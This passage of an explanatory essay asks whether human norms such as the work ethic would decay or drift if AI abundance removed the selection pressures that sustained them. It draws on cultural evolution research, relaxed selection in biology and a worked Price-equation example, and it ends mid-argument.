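# What happens to human values when AI abundance removes functional selection on norms

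## The question, its terms and the argument in five steps

Most societies have a norm that healthy adults should work. Parents teach it to their children, and neighbours gossip about people who ignore it. Several things could have kept the norm in place. A farming household whose adults did not work went hungry and had fewer surviving children to pass its habits on to. A village of hard workers could feed more people, or more soldiers, than a less hardworking one. People could also see which families had full barns and imitate them. All of these depend on a link between work and food. If AI systems produced everything people need, and everyone got a share whether they worked or not, nobody's income would depend on following the norm. It is unclear whether the norm would then survive, fade or turn into something else.

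The same puzzle arises for norms about thrift, honesty, marriage or raising children, wherever those norms lasted because the people who held them did better than others. The question draws mostly on the study of cultural evolution, which treats cultural change as an evolutionary process with its own kinds of inheritance and selection. It also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, because people working on alignment usually assume that those values will still exist in recognisable form while the AI acts on them.

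### Norms, values and copying

A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow and enforce by approval or punishment. Punishments range from correction, disapproving body language and gossip to ostracism and violence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). A value is something a person or group treats as worth pursuing or protecting for its own sake. Someone who works only to avoid gossip is following a norm without valuing work itself. Someone who does value it would keep busy even alone on an island, where nobody could enforce a norm. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses "value" more broadly, for any "systematic preferences" that lead people to choose one option over another, and adds that people are unaware of most of theirs.

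A cultural trait is any belief, norm, value or practice that a person acquires from other people through social learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who counts any learning that other people influence as social and contrasts it with individual learning, in which someone observes or interacts with the environment directly. The two overlap a good deal, since other people have already shaped nearly every environment that people learn from.

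Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, describes several "transmission biases" in how people copy each other, where bias means only that the copying is not random. Three of them matter most here.

- Content bias is the tendency to adopt some ideas because minds find them appealing, memorable or convincing, whoever holds them.
- Conformist bias is the tendency to copy the majority more often than its size would predict. If 60% of a group hold a norm, an unbiased learner has a 60% chance of picking it up and a conformist learner has a higher one.
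- Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others admire, including in matters unrelated to their success.

*Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) distinguishes prestige bias from success bias, which is copying whoever visibly does best. Success is often hard to observe, so learners rely on signs of it. In the paper's example, a reader with no training in economics chooses between two textbooks on the subject and takes the one by the Nobel laureate. Some signs, such as job titles, clothing or a confident manner, are easy to observe but may have little to do with competence.

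Functional selection occurs when a norm spreads or dies out because of how it affects its holders' survival, wealth or cooperation. In the farming village, this happens through children, through imitation of prosperous families, and through competition between villages. Researchers call the last of these cultural group selection, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them outlast other groups, absorb them or are copied by them. Prestige bias aids functional selection only to the extent that people admire those whose habits serve them well.

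The word "because" matters in the definition, since a norm of hard work might also have spread because landlords and employers profited from it and had the power to impose it. The biologist Richard Lewontin and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued in 1999 that cultural change has no real counterpart to natural selection, and that evolutionary accounts of it leave out these relations of power. If they are right about a given norm, the end of scarcity threatens it only by changing who has power over whom.

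### Two words that cause trouble: "adaptive" and "drift"

A trait is adaptive if it helps its holders survive or reproduce, and maladaptive if it makes them less likely to do so. Neither term is a moral judgment, so a custom of raiding weaker neighbours can be adaptive and still be wrong. A useful norm is not always adaptive either, since a norm that makes people rich may also leave them with few children.

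The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to care about adaptiveness anyway. In the blog post *Our Big Oops*, he observes that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This is a good reason for people with very long-term projects, but a weaker one for someone who cares mainly about the well-being of people alive today.

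"Drift" has a narrow technical meaning and a wide one. The narrow one, neutral drift, is random change in how common a trait is, caused only by chance in who copies whom. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* notes that imitating the successful can produce something like natural selection, while more random copying resembles genetic drift. If 60 of a town's 100 people hold the work norm and each member of the next generation copies one person at random, the expected number of holders stays at 60, but chance will typically move it by about five in either direction. In a population of a million with the same proportions, the typical movement is only about 0.05 percentage points, so a large society would lose a norm very slowly through neutral drift alone.

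Archaeologists have tried to distinguish drift from selection. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* recounts how, in the 1990s, Neiman compared the diversity of decorated pottery from southern Illinois with the diversity that purely random copying would produce. A close match points to drift and a mismatch to selection.

Hanson uses "cultural drift" more broadly, to mean net movement of a whole culture's norms away from adaptive ones, whether random or directed. This includes predictable slides back towards human nature after selection had moved people away from it. Hanson gives laziness as one example and expects such a slide to bring less work, among other changes. On this view, the work norm would erode predictably once it stopped being useful, rather than wander at random.

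Value drift is a change in values that is not a response to better reasons or information and that earlier holders would not accept on reflection. It is a separate idea because it includes a judgement about the change. Abandoning a norm because of a good argument against it is not value drift, however useful the norm was. The opposite is value lock-in, in which one set of values stays fixed for a very long time.

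### AI abundance, and how near it is

AI abundance is a condition in which AI produces so much that people's material welfare no longer depends on their work, skills or norms. This output must also be widely distributed, because if a few owners kept everything machines made, most people's welfare would still depend on their work, skills or norms.

*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) gives an early, optimistic account of such a world. It describes abundance as the practical end of the constraints that make agents compete for limited resources. Everyone then takes survival for granted, and "images, narratives and values" replace physical constraints in steering social evolution. Veitas and Weinbaum expect great diversity to follow, and they welcome it. But the mechanism they describe does not guarantee a good result, since a narrative can win followers without being true or good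 for them.

AI abundance does not exist at the end of 2026, and AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The median expert in an April and May survey gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Abundance would come later because AI would also have to do physical work, but Todd found that almost everyone's forecasts over the previous 18 months had been too slow.

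### An early statement: "This Is the Dream Time"

The idea that wealth frees beliefs from selection is older than the current wave of AI. Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009) compares the present with the distant past and the distant future. Our distant ancestors lived near subsistence and believed many false things, but their errors rarely made them much worse off. Hanson expects our distant descendants to live near subsistence too, and their behaviour to fit their circumstances again. The rich period in between is the "dreamtime", when people can hold "non-adaptive values", act on them and still live long and happy lives, because their wealth softens the consequences.

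The cushion explains why strange values survive, but Hanson attributes their origin to other causes. People seem to have evolved to put more effort into displays of morality, charity and patriotism when times are good, and by ancestral standards times are now always good. Professional writers and artists tell far more persuasive stories than our ancestors heard. Knowledge has also grown so quickly that many people find it hard to rule anything out.

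Hanson does not expect the dreamtime to last. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, while the galaxy holds only about 10^70 atoms. Growth must therefore slow, and unless strong central controls prevent it, the groups that have the most children will multiply until income per person falls back towards subsistence. Abundance is therefore temporary in this account, though possibly long-lasting. Whether it must end depends heavily on whether such controls are possible, and a civilisation with advanced AI might be able to impose them.

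The essay is weak evidence because Hanson does not measure how well adapted ancestral beliefs were, and some of the beliefs it lists as modern delusions, including democracy, are matters of political dispute. Just before the essay's fifteenth anniversary, Hanson wrote in the post *dreamtime drift* that the essay covered the loss of cultural variety and selection but omitted that culture had also begun to change faster from within. This correction is part of Hanson's later, fuller argument about cultural drift, in which falling birth rates are the main example.

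### The five premises

Put together, the worry about AI abundance and human values runs as follows.

1. Selection for usefulness shaped many human norms and holds them in place.
2. AI abundance removes that selection.
3. Without it, norms change in ways unrelated to their usefulness.
4. The change is large and fast.
5. Its results are ones that people today would reject on reflection.

The conclusion is that human values are not a stable thing to align AI to.

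The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about 17%.

Premise 1 combines a claim about history with a claim about the present, and the historical claim could be true even if the other is false. Gossip, approval and shame hold a norm in place day to day, and they may continue long after the reason for them has gone. Heylighen describes a biological parallel in which animals carry inner substitutes for natural selection. A sense of taste that distinguishes food from poison, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. The animal would presumably still do this on an island where every bitter berry was harmless. Shame about idleness might likewise persist after hunger is gone.

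Premise 1 also has a weaker version. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), some cultural variants spread because they benefit the people who adopt them, while others exploit psychological weaknesses or coerce people into taking part, much as parasites do. Both kinds have needed human hosts, and that dependence worked as "a kind of guardrail" against the most extreme mismatches between culture and human welfare. On this reading, selection mostly removed the norms that ruined their hosts, but it never made norms good. Abundance would put that safeguard at risk.

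A model from Google DeepMind makes the step from premise 2 to premise 3 easier to see. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a person's values as a point V in a space of possible values, and the values that would serve that person best under current conditions as another point E. The person's direct utility is exp(−βd²), where d is the distance between V and E and β sets how steeply utility falls with distance. At each step V moves for four reasons:

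- small random exploration;
- a pull towards the average values of the person's neighbours;
- a pull towards a personal AI assistant's record of what the person has valued so far;
- learning from experience, which moves V towards E by an amount w(E − V).

Tomašev and colleagues built the model to study lock-in, but it can also represent AI abundance as the case where β falls to zero. Utility is then the same whatever anyone values, so there is nothing to learn from experience and w falls to zero as well. None of the three remaining forces involves E, which is what premise 3 asserts.

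The same exercise shows that premise 4 does not follow from the first three. With learning gone, two of the three remaining forces pull people towards values that they or their neighbours already hold, and the random part largely averages out across a big population. Values in this simplified world would be free to change in any direction but might hardly change. Premise 4 also needs a strong force that shifts values, such as prestige bias, content bias or the slide towards human nature that Hanson describes.

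The work norm stops being a good example at premise 5, because many people today would be glad if their great-grandchildren felt no shame about idleness. If abundance changed only norms like this one, the result would be closer to a liberation than a loss. The premise needs cases such as honesty, care for strangers or the refusal to be cruel, where people would still object to the change after reflection. It also needs an account of whose reflection counts, since people today disagree about many norms.

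How much the conclusion would matter in practice depends on the alignment target, which is what developers build an AI system to serve, such as instructions, present preferences or idealised values. A system that follows its users' current wishes would go along with a change in values, good or bad, while one that held to the values of 2026 would resist any change, including moral progress.

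## Did selection ever keep norms useful?

According to Premise 1, selection for usefulness shaped many norms and keeps them in place. This is one of several competing explanations of why norms exist, and a plainly useful norm shows how they differ.

Among some foragers of the Kalahari, a hunter who killed a large animal could eat only its ribs and a shoulder blade. The hunter's wife received the meat and fat around the hindquarters, which she had to cook in the open and share with other women. Young men could eat only the abdominal walls, kidneys and genitals. In *How Social Norms Are Like Chili Peppers*, Turchin takes this example from a book by Joseph Henrich and explains that the taboos spread a carcass across the whole band. Even a skilled hunter often comes home with nothing, so sharing gives everyone some meat on most days.

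The taboos might exist because bands that shared outlasted bands that did not. Hunters might also have noticed that people who shared ate better in bad weeks. Perhaps each member of the band pressed for a rule that gave them a share of other people's meat, or perhaps disgust at forbidden meat is easy to teach. Everyone may also have shared because hoarders were punished. Each explanation has its own body of research, and each implies a different effect of abundance.

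### Competition between groups

Hanson gives a strong version of premise 1 in the post *Cultural Network Structure*, attributing democracy, gender equality, legal due process, the rules of just war and norms of good parenting mostly to the cultural evolution of groups. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) make the most thorough case for this kind of selection in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*. They describe three ways a norm that benefits a group can spread.

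- Groups with the norm grow faster, split into daughter groups or win wars, and so replace groups without it.
- People move from badly run groups to better-run ones.
- Members of less successful groups copy the norms of more successful ones.

The Turkana, about a million people in northern Kenya, show how a norm can help a group in war. They have no central command, yet their cattle raids on neighbouring peoples involve 315 men on average, most of them not close relatives. Raids between ethnic groups account for half of all deaths among Turkana men, so each man has good reason to stay home. The raids happen anyway because their peers punish men who show cowardice.

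Copying can be entirely peaceful. British firms made the first synthetic dyes, but German firms persuaded provincial governments to support university chemists, hired the chemists' students and built the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 German firms dominated the world dye market. British and American firms, universities and governments later copied the German system on a large scale.

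Competition can only select among groups that differ. A norm that costs the individual but benefits the group can spread if

B/C > (1 − F)/F

where B is the benefit to the group, C is the cost to the individual, and F is the share of all variation in the norm that lies between groups rather than within them. If F is 1%, the benefit has to be more than 99 times the cost. At 10% it has to be more than nine times the cost, and at 50% it only has to exceed the cost. Richerson and colleagues calculated F from sources such as the World Values Survey and found values consistently above 1%, with some above 60%. For neighbouring groups, cultural differences are about ten times as large as genetic ones, which makes group selection much more plausible for norms than for genes.

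These numbers show that group selection could work on norms, not that it did. People in two countries may also answer a survey differently because their incomes or laws differ. Evidence from behaviour is a little better. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Researchers ran the game in a Tanzanian village with two ethnic groups. The Sukuma, whose population is expanding, made some of the highest average offers ever measured, while the Pimbwe made quite low ones. The Sukuma also have an elaborate system of village government that the Pimbwe lack. Group selection would produce this pattern, but one pair of groups can't establish that generosity or good government caused the expansion.

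Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated how often groups in New Guinea died out or lost their separate identity. At those rates, selection between groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single norm that benefits the group to most groups. Richerson and colleagues consider this consistent with the gradual growth of human societies over the last 10,000 years.

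The estimate also implies a limit on how well this route can maintain a norm. Suppose a norm takes 500 years to spread from 10% of groups to 90% along an S-shaped curve. The odds that a group holds it then rise by about 0.9% a year. If more than 0.9% of the groups that hold the norm abandon it each year for some other reason, it disappears despite the selection. If the spread takes 1,000 years, the limit is about 0.4%. So if people would give up a norm within a lifetime if they could, something else must be maintaining it.

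Hanson's examples have the same problem. Democracy has been replacing autocracy for only about 200 years, and gender equality is even more recent. Richerson and colleagues suggest that democracy may have spread partly because democracies win more of their wars. But if group selection spread these norms, it must have done so mostly through copying, which is faster.

Copying successful groups has its own obstacles. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, point out that rulers can block useful institutions that threaten them. Tsar Nicholas I of Russia, for example, resisted factories and railways because he feared that workers gathered in cities would organise. Singh (2025), in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, adds that a harmful belief may be so appealing that every group adopts it. If belief in witches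 weakens every group equally, competition between groups can't remove it.

### Copying what works

A norm can also spread within a group because the people who follow it visibly do well. Richerson and colleagues report that participants in laboratory experiments, most of them students, tend to copy successful people when they can see who is successful, and typically copy the majority when they can't.

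Sociobiologists also make a general argument that learned behaviour should be useful. As Rogers (1988) describes it in *Does biology constrain culture*, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture if learned behaviours tended to reduce survival and reproduction. This is a reasonable argument about culture as a whole, but it gives little reason to think that any particular norm is useful. A capacity for learning can aid survival and reproduction on average even if people also pick up many behaviours that don't.

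The larger difficulty is that people have to be able to tell which practices work. Boiling water prevents disease, but its benefits are delayed and irregular, and Singh notes that the practice often fails to spread. Even a hunter's skill is hard to judge, because daily results depend so much on luck.

Norms are harder to evaluate than tools. A farmer can test a new plough on one field, but one person can't test trial by jury, because it has no effect until many people accept it. *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?* (Molho, Peña and colleagues, 2024) concludes that there are constraints on producing new variants of norms and institutions that don't apply to material technologies. Copying what works is therefore a good explanation for personal habits such as thrift and hard work, but a weaker one for rules that need a whole community.

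### Rules that seem to serve people's goals

In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, Singh (2022) argues that people keep the practices that seem to achieve their goals. This "subjective selection" often favours useful things, because people can usually tell whether a spear kills deer, but it can also favour things that only appear to work.

Singh's main example is shamans, specialists who enter unusual states of mind to deal with spirits and who offer services such as healing and divination. One survey of 47 cultures found them in more than 90%. Singh finds little evidence for the benefits that some researchers attribute to shamanism, but plenty of evidence that clients believe in it. People facing illness or drought want some control over events, and they find it plausible that a shaman who seems different from ordinary humans can provide it.

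Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki argue that rules also reflect the goals of whoever has the power to enforce them. On merchant ships, the owners hired a captain whom the law allowed to use force, and the rules favoured the captain. Pirates owned their ships jointly, had more democratic rules and shared their takings. Among the Kachin of highland Burma, villagers who lived under a chief but were not related to him owed him a hind leg from every four-footed animal they killed. Other Kachin villages treated their lineages as equals and paid no such tribute.

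A rule can also satisfy the people who use it without doing much for the group. In northern Somalia, people formed groups of up to several thousand members to pay compensation after a killing. The payment ended the immediate hostility, but each member's share was so small that it did little to deter the next killing.

Subjective selection and group selection offer competing explanations for belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. Supporters of group selection argue that the belief spread because it made groups more cooperative. Singh argues that people promote it because they think it will make *other people* behave. In a 2024 review of the field's theoretical problems, Nichols and colleagues report mixed evidence for the group-selection account. Cross-cultural experiments support a link between the belief and cooperation, but several experiments that reminded people of religion failed to replicate,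 and it is unclear whether the belief helped societies become more complex. Surveys give Singh's account some support, since people who trust others less endorse such beliefs more. But the causation could also run the other way, since a religion that emphasizes punishment might teach distrust.

Singh argues that explanations based on subjective selection are testable because each has to name a specific goal. If people consult shamans to cure illness, for example, they should do so less once they have a treatment they consider better. Without a named goal, subjective selection could explain any surviving custom, because someone could always say that the custom must have seemed useful.

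Subjective selection and group selection can also work together. In 1957, young Mexican American inmates in a California prison formed a gang to defend themselves. Membership was exclusive and lifelong. The gang came to dominate the prison, and other inmates responded by forming similar gangs. The inmates designed the rules for their own safety, and competition between gangs then spread the rules that worked.

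### Ideas that minds favour

The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed that some ideas are "attractors", forms that people tend to arrive at even when they start from something else. Someone who hears *Little Red Riding Hood* without its happy ending is likely to put one back when retelling it. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares this to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy a little darker than the original. After enough rounds of copying copies, the page is black, and the machine then appears to work perfectly. Traditions may likewise look faithfully copied because they have already reached a form that people reproduce easily.

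Morin's own evidence comes from portraits. People, including babies, prefer to look at faces that look straight at them. Younger Renaissance painters produced more portraits with a direct gaze than their elders had, so in this case the appeal of the image outweighed the influence of famous older painters.

The best candidates for norms that selection kept useful are those that appear nearly everywhere. Marriage is one, and utopian communities have abolished it only briefly. Institutions for redressing wrongs are another, though their details vary a great deal. In some societies an offender hands over pigs and fruit trees, and in others the victim's side spears the offender in the leg. Attraction might explain why people everywhere feel that a wrong calls for redress, but it doesn't explain the form that redress takes. Singh thinks that shared goals explain the similarities between societies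 better than memorability does.

Critics say psychologists have tested most of these supposedly universal preferences on small groups of Western students. Morin accepts that some of his earlier claims went too far, but argues that an idea only needs an advantage with most people in most settings, as salty food has over unsalted food. Alberto Acerbi and Alex Mesoudi object instead that older concepts such as content bias already cover what attraction explains. Their objection matters little for abundance, because on either view an idea's appeal comes from human psychology and does not depend on people being poor.

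### Norms that punishment holds in place

In all the explanations so far, a norm has some merit, real or apparent. In 1992, Boyd and Richerson published a model in which a norm needs none, in a paper titled *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

In a hypothetical village, everyone has to wear a heavy, useless black hat on market day. Wearing it lowers a villager's comfort by 2 units, and punishment by the neighbours lowers it by 10. The table shows what a villager gets in three situations.

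| | Neighbours punish bare heads | Neighbours punish nobody | Neighbours punish hats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear the hat | −2 | −2 | −12 |
| Go bareheaded | −10 | 0 | 0 |

A sensible villager wears the hat if the neighbours punish bare heads, because losing 2 is better than losing 10, and goes bareheaded if they punish hats. Either custom can last indefinitely once people expect it, because nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Economists call this an equilibrium.

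The model still needs a reason for people to punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who obey the rule but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish, because punishers take a loss that the others avoid. Boyd and Richerson's solution is that villagers also punish anyone who fails to punish. If villagers lose 1 by confronting a bareheaded neighbour and 10 by looking away, they will confront the neighbour. Once nearly everyone wears a hat, villagers lose almost nothing by enforcing the rule, because there is hardly anyone left to confront. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a later model, by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, in which group members punish cheaters together.

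An experiment in 16 societies suggests that punishment can support bad norms as well as good ones. Over ten rounds, players could contribute money to a common project and punish one another. Richerson and colleagues report that cooperation was high where people punished those who gave little. In some societies, players also punished those who gave a lot, and cooperation there was low.

Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki object that models like this one usually treat punishing as equally hard for everyone and ignore what the punishers stand to gain. In practice, a chief can punish more easily than a servant can, and will not bother to enforce a rule that hurts chiefs. Punishment can still sustain a wide range of norms, but "anything else" is too broad.

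Richerson and colleagues build on the 1992 result. In their account, punishment keeps different norms stable in different groups, and competition between the groups determines which norms spread. This separates the two halves of premise 1, because selection may explain why a society has one norm rather than another, while punishment explains why people follow it today.

### What each explanation predicts under abundance

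The evidence supports the historical half of premise 1 for some norms, particularly those about fighting, cooperation and business. The evidence that selection holds norms in place now is much weaker. These explanations can also all be true of the same norm, so the effect of abundance depends on which one contributes most to sustaining the norm.

If competition between groups does keep norms useful, abundance could eventually change a great deal. If no group could starve and none was visibly better off than another, the benefit B in the earlier formula would be zero, and group selection would not favor any norm that puts its followers at a disadvantage. Groups might still differ in birth rates or military strength, and then B would be smaller but not zero. Any change would also start slowly, unless something else was already working against the norm.

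Copying what works would become unreliable faster, because when everyone has plenty, people can't use wealth to tell whose habits work. They would probably go on copying those they consider successful, but they would have to judge success by something other than wealth, such as fame.

Under subjective selection, people would still have goals. They would need fewer rules for securing food and would put more effort into rules about status, companionship and entertainment. Rules tend to favour whoever can enforce them, so they might also shift towards the interests of those who control what AI produces.

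Attraction would continue without selection, so norms that already suit human minds would hardly move. Other norms might sit partway between the form that minds favour, A, and the most useful form, E. If attraction pulls with strength a and selection with strength s, the norm settles at (aA + sE)/(a + s). Without selection it moves to A, covering a fraction s/(a + s) of the distance between A and E. That fraction is about 9% if selection was a tenth as strong as attraction, and half if the two were equally strong.

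Norms that rest on punishment could survive for a long time and then collapse. Suppose a norm requires people to wear hats, which is an inconvenience of 2 units. The penalty for not wearing one rises in proportion to the share of neighbours who punish, up to 10 units if all of them do, so people wear hats as long as more than 20% punish. If people then come to depend less on their neighbours, the full penalty might fall to 4 units, which would raise the threshold to 50%. People would keep wearing hats while enforcement stayed above that threshold, but everyone would stop soon after it fell below. Some penalties, such as gossip and shame, may hurt just as much in a rich society. Abundance could also make a norm easier to follow, and a norm that is easy to follow needs very little enforcement.

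| What holds the norm in place | Expected change if material need disappears | Norms most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between groups | Large, but slow to begin | Costly duties to the group, such as courage in war |
| Copying what works | Large | Private habits, such as thrift and hard work |
| Subjective selection | Redirected towards other goals | Rules for obtaining and dividing food |
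| Cultural attraction | Little, unless selection was strong | Norms that go against common inclinations |
| Punishment | Long stability, then sudden shifts | Norms enforced by people whose help others need |

Wealth can disrupt a norm that depends on enforcement, as it did in medieval Genoa. Genoese merchants long kept one another honest through personal reputation. As they grew richer, they had more business to manage and less time to keep track of everyone's conduct. They eventually replaced the reputation system with formal law modelled on Roman law, and courts took over from gossip in supporting honest dealing.

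Food sharing is a closer comparison. Anthropologists have long observed that when foragers begin to store food, communal rights to energy-rich foods give way to private property. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki explain that people with full stores can get through a bad season even if they haven't shared food with their neighbours beforehand. This fits subjective selection well, because people replaced the old rule with one that suited their new situation rather than simply letting it decay.

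The Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, are an apparent exception. Families more involved in the market economy share about as much as others do, despite having more income. They still need their neighbours, because the market has not protected them from ordinary risks and has brought some new ones.

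## What happens to a trait when its function stops mattering

The Tsimane and the foragers who began to store food are too few cases to show what usually happens to a trait once the reason for it has gone. Biologists have many more, because animals and plants often end up in places where an old danger is missing. They call this relaxed selection, the weakening or removal of a selection pressure that used to maintain a trait. Fish that colonise a dark cave no longer need eyes, for example, and a plant on an island without grazing animals no longer needs its poisons.

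### What decides whether a trait decays

Biologists can often predict how a species will change when a new danger appears. According to *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009), they can make no clear prediction when an old danger disappears, because the result depends on everything else that acts on the trait.

A trait that is a burden should disappear quickly once its benefit has gone. Some traits are a burden everywhere. Mosquitoes that resist insecticide carry an altered enzyme that works less well in their nervous system, and where nobody sprays they are often worse off than ordinary mosquitoes. Other traits become a burden only in new surroundings. The bony armour of the stickleback, a small fish, slows its growth in fresh water but not in salt water. A trait that is no burden should decay slowly, as harmful mutations build up. In trembling aspen, such mutations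 lower sexual fitness by only about 0.01% to 0.1% a year.

A trait can also survive because it has another use. Flightless steamer-ducks paddle with their wings. Some bushcrickets reproduce asexually and have no mates to listen for, but they can still hear, perhaps because hearing helps them avoid bats. A trait also tends to persist if it shares genes or nerve circuits with something useful. Such links can also favor a trait's loss. In one cavefish, the signal that makes the eyes degenerate also produces more taste buds, which may help the fish find food in the dark.

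The genetic basis of a trait affects how suddenly it can disappear. Some wild fruit flies lost a wing spot through two to seven DNA changes in a single gene. Newcomers can also speed up a loss. After a clean-up of cadmium pollution at one site, the worms there lost most of their resistance to the metal within 9 to 18 generations, probably in part because non-resistant worms moved in.

Lahti and colleagues report that most studies that looked for selection against useless traits found it. Biologists used to assume that such traits decayed by chance. But few field studies have measured well how much a useless trait reduces survival or reproduction, or established when selection stopped maintaining it, so predictions about how quickly these traits decay remain largely untested in the wild.

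### Flies that lost a trait and wasps that kept one

In a laboratory, researchers know exactly when selection stopped. *Effects of evolutionary history on genome wide and phenotypic convergence in Drosophila* (Phillips, Rutledge and colleagues, 2018) describes fruit flies whose ancestors were selected for surviving drought for about 260 generations. Only 10–20% of each generation survived. At the height of selection, the selected flies lasted about 50 hours longer in dry air than control flies. The laboratory then kept both groups in ordinary conditions for about 230 generations, and the gap shrank to 1.78 hours, too small to distinguish from chance.

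The flies with drought-selected ancestors still differed from the controls in one way, living about a week longer in normal conditions. This advantage had appeared early in the selection for drought resistance, faded as that selection continued, and later returned. Long life may have been useful in the new conditions or merely harmless, but the experiment could not show which.

Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, got a different result with a wasp species that lays its eggs in fly pupae and can learn to associate a colour with finding them. They bred from fast-learning females for ten generations, then stopped selecting for learning. Twenty-two generations later, the descendants still scored 16.6 points higher than controls on a scale where 0 means no learned preference and 100 means a perfect one. The researchers found no sign that fast learning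 reduced lifespan, fat reserves, body size or number of eggs.

They still infer that the ability was slowly declining and put the wasps at a slight disadvantage, because a third group, which they kept selecting every six or seven generations, scored 8.5 points higher still. But the occasional selection might have improved that group further. If so, the wasps left alone may hardly have declined at all.

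The fly and wasp results fit the idea that less burdensome traits last longer, but they are a poor test of it because the flies had ten times as many generations to change. After only 22 generations, the flies might also have kept much of their resistance.

### Behaviour that outlasts its reason

A trait may lose its benefit, or it may become harmful. In *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022) call the second case reversed selection and expect it to remove traits faster than the first. Male field crickets in Hawaii sing to attract females, but the song also attracts parasitic flies. Many males have lost the wing structures that make the sound, but they still move their wings as if singing.

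A vestigial behaviour is one that selection used to maintain but that no longer benefits the animal. Such behaviour can last a very long time. Some populations of Californian ground squirrels have lived without snakes for at least 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom, yet still recognise snakes and approach snake-like sticks with caution. Guppies that researchers moved to a stream with few predators evolved brighter males within about 50 generations, but kept swimming in defensive schools.

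Rayner and colleagues suggest several reasons why behaviour might outlast physical traits. A fear of snakes hardly burdens an animal that never meets one, whereas the animal has to build and maintain a body part whether or not it uses it. Behaviours also share nerve circuits, which makes it harder for evolution to remove just one. Nobody has yet measured how general the pattern is, and biologists are more likely to notice a behaviour that has outlasted its function than one that has disappeared.

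Some behaviour fades without any genetic change. Moose that grow up without predators are less watchful, but they keep the capacity, and mothers who lose calves to returning wolves quickly become watchful.

If norms follow similar rules, abundance would affect them unevenly. Following a work norm takes time and effort every day, so people have a constant reason to drop it once it no longer benefits them. A norm of courage in war requires very little in peacetime, and people might go on professing it for generations without having to act on it.

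### Selection and transmission in the Price equation

A norm can become rarer because fewer people copy those who hold it, or because learners alter or drop it as they pick it up. The geneticist George Price devised an equation that separates these two causes, and Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to culture. It can be written as

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

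where z is how much of the trait a person has and w is the number of learners that person influences. On the left is the change in the average value of the trait from one round of learning to the next, multiplied by the average of w.

The first term on the right is selection, the covariance between influence and the trait. It is positive if people with more of the trait attract more learners. The second term is transmission, the average difference in the trait between learners and the people they learned from, with more weight on people who influence many learners. This term is usually close to zero in genetics because cells copy DNA accurately, but it rarely is in culture because people forget, misunderstand, simplify and improve what they learn.

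Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 rounds, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. In one version, people admired complicated songs, so the singers who were best at them attracted more learners. But the learners forgot some of the surprising parts and filled the gaps with something more obvious, so songs became steadily simpler even though selection favoured complicated ones. In another version, learners preferred to copy simple songs and, on average, didn't make them simpler or more complicated. The decline in complexity looked almost the same. Historians who see a value spreading therefore can't conclude from the trend alone that the people who held it were more successful or more admired.

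The two terms are also hard to separate in real data. Mesoudi (2020) notes in *Cultural selection and biased transformation* that the second term measures transmission alone only if selection is very weak and does not depend on how common the trait is. Otherwise it includes other influences, such as changes in the environment. An invented example avoids this problem because its rules are known.

### A norm that loses its advantage

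Suppose 1,000 people live in a town where hard work is rewarded, so learners are 10% more likely to copy someone who holds the norm of hard work than someone who doesn't. But following the norm is tiring, and 5% of the learners who adopt it soon drop it.

If 450 people hold the norm, about 474 of the next 1,000 learners will pick it up, and about 24 of those 474 will drop it, which leaves 450 again. The norm has settled at 45% of the town, and if chance raised or lowered that share, it would move back towards 45%.

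In the Price equation, z is 1 for people who hold the norm and 0 for everyone else. The selection term is 0.1 × 0.45 × 0.55, or +0.02475, and the transmission term is 1.1 × 0.45 × (−0.05), or −0.02475. The share of people who hold the norm stays constant because the gain from selection equals the loss in transmission.

If AI makes everyone equally well off and learners no longer have a reason to prefer hard workers, the selection term falls to zero, but learners go on dropping the norm at the same rate. The share of the town that holds the norm then halves about every 13.5 rounds. It falls from 45% to 22.5%, then to about 11%, and is below 1% after 75 rounds.

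The norm can be lost even if selection only weakens. The table shows where the norm ends up if work is still rewarded, but less than before.

| How much more often learners copy holders | Long-run share of the town with the norm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45% |
| 8% | 32.5% |
| 6% | 11.7% |
| 5% or less | 0% |

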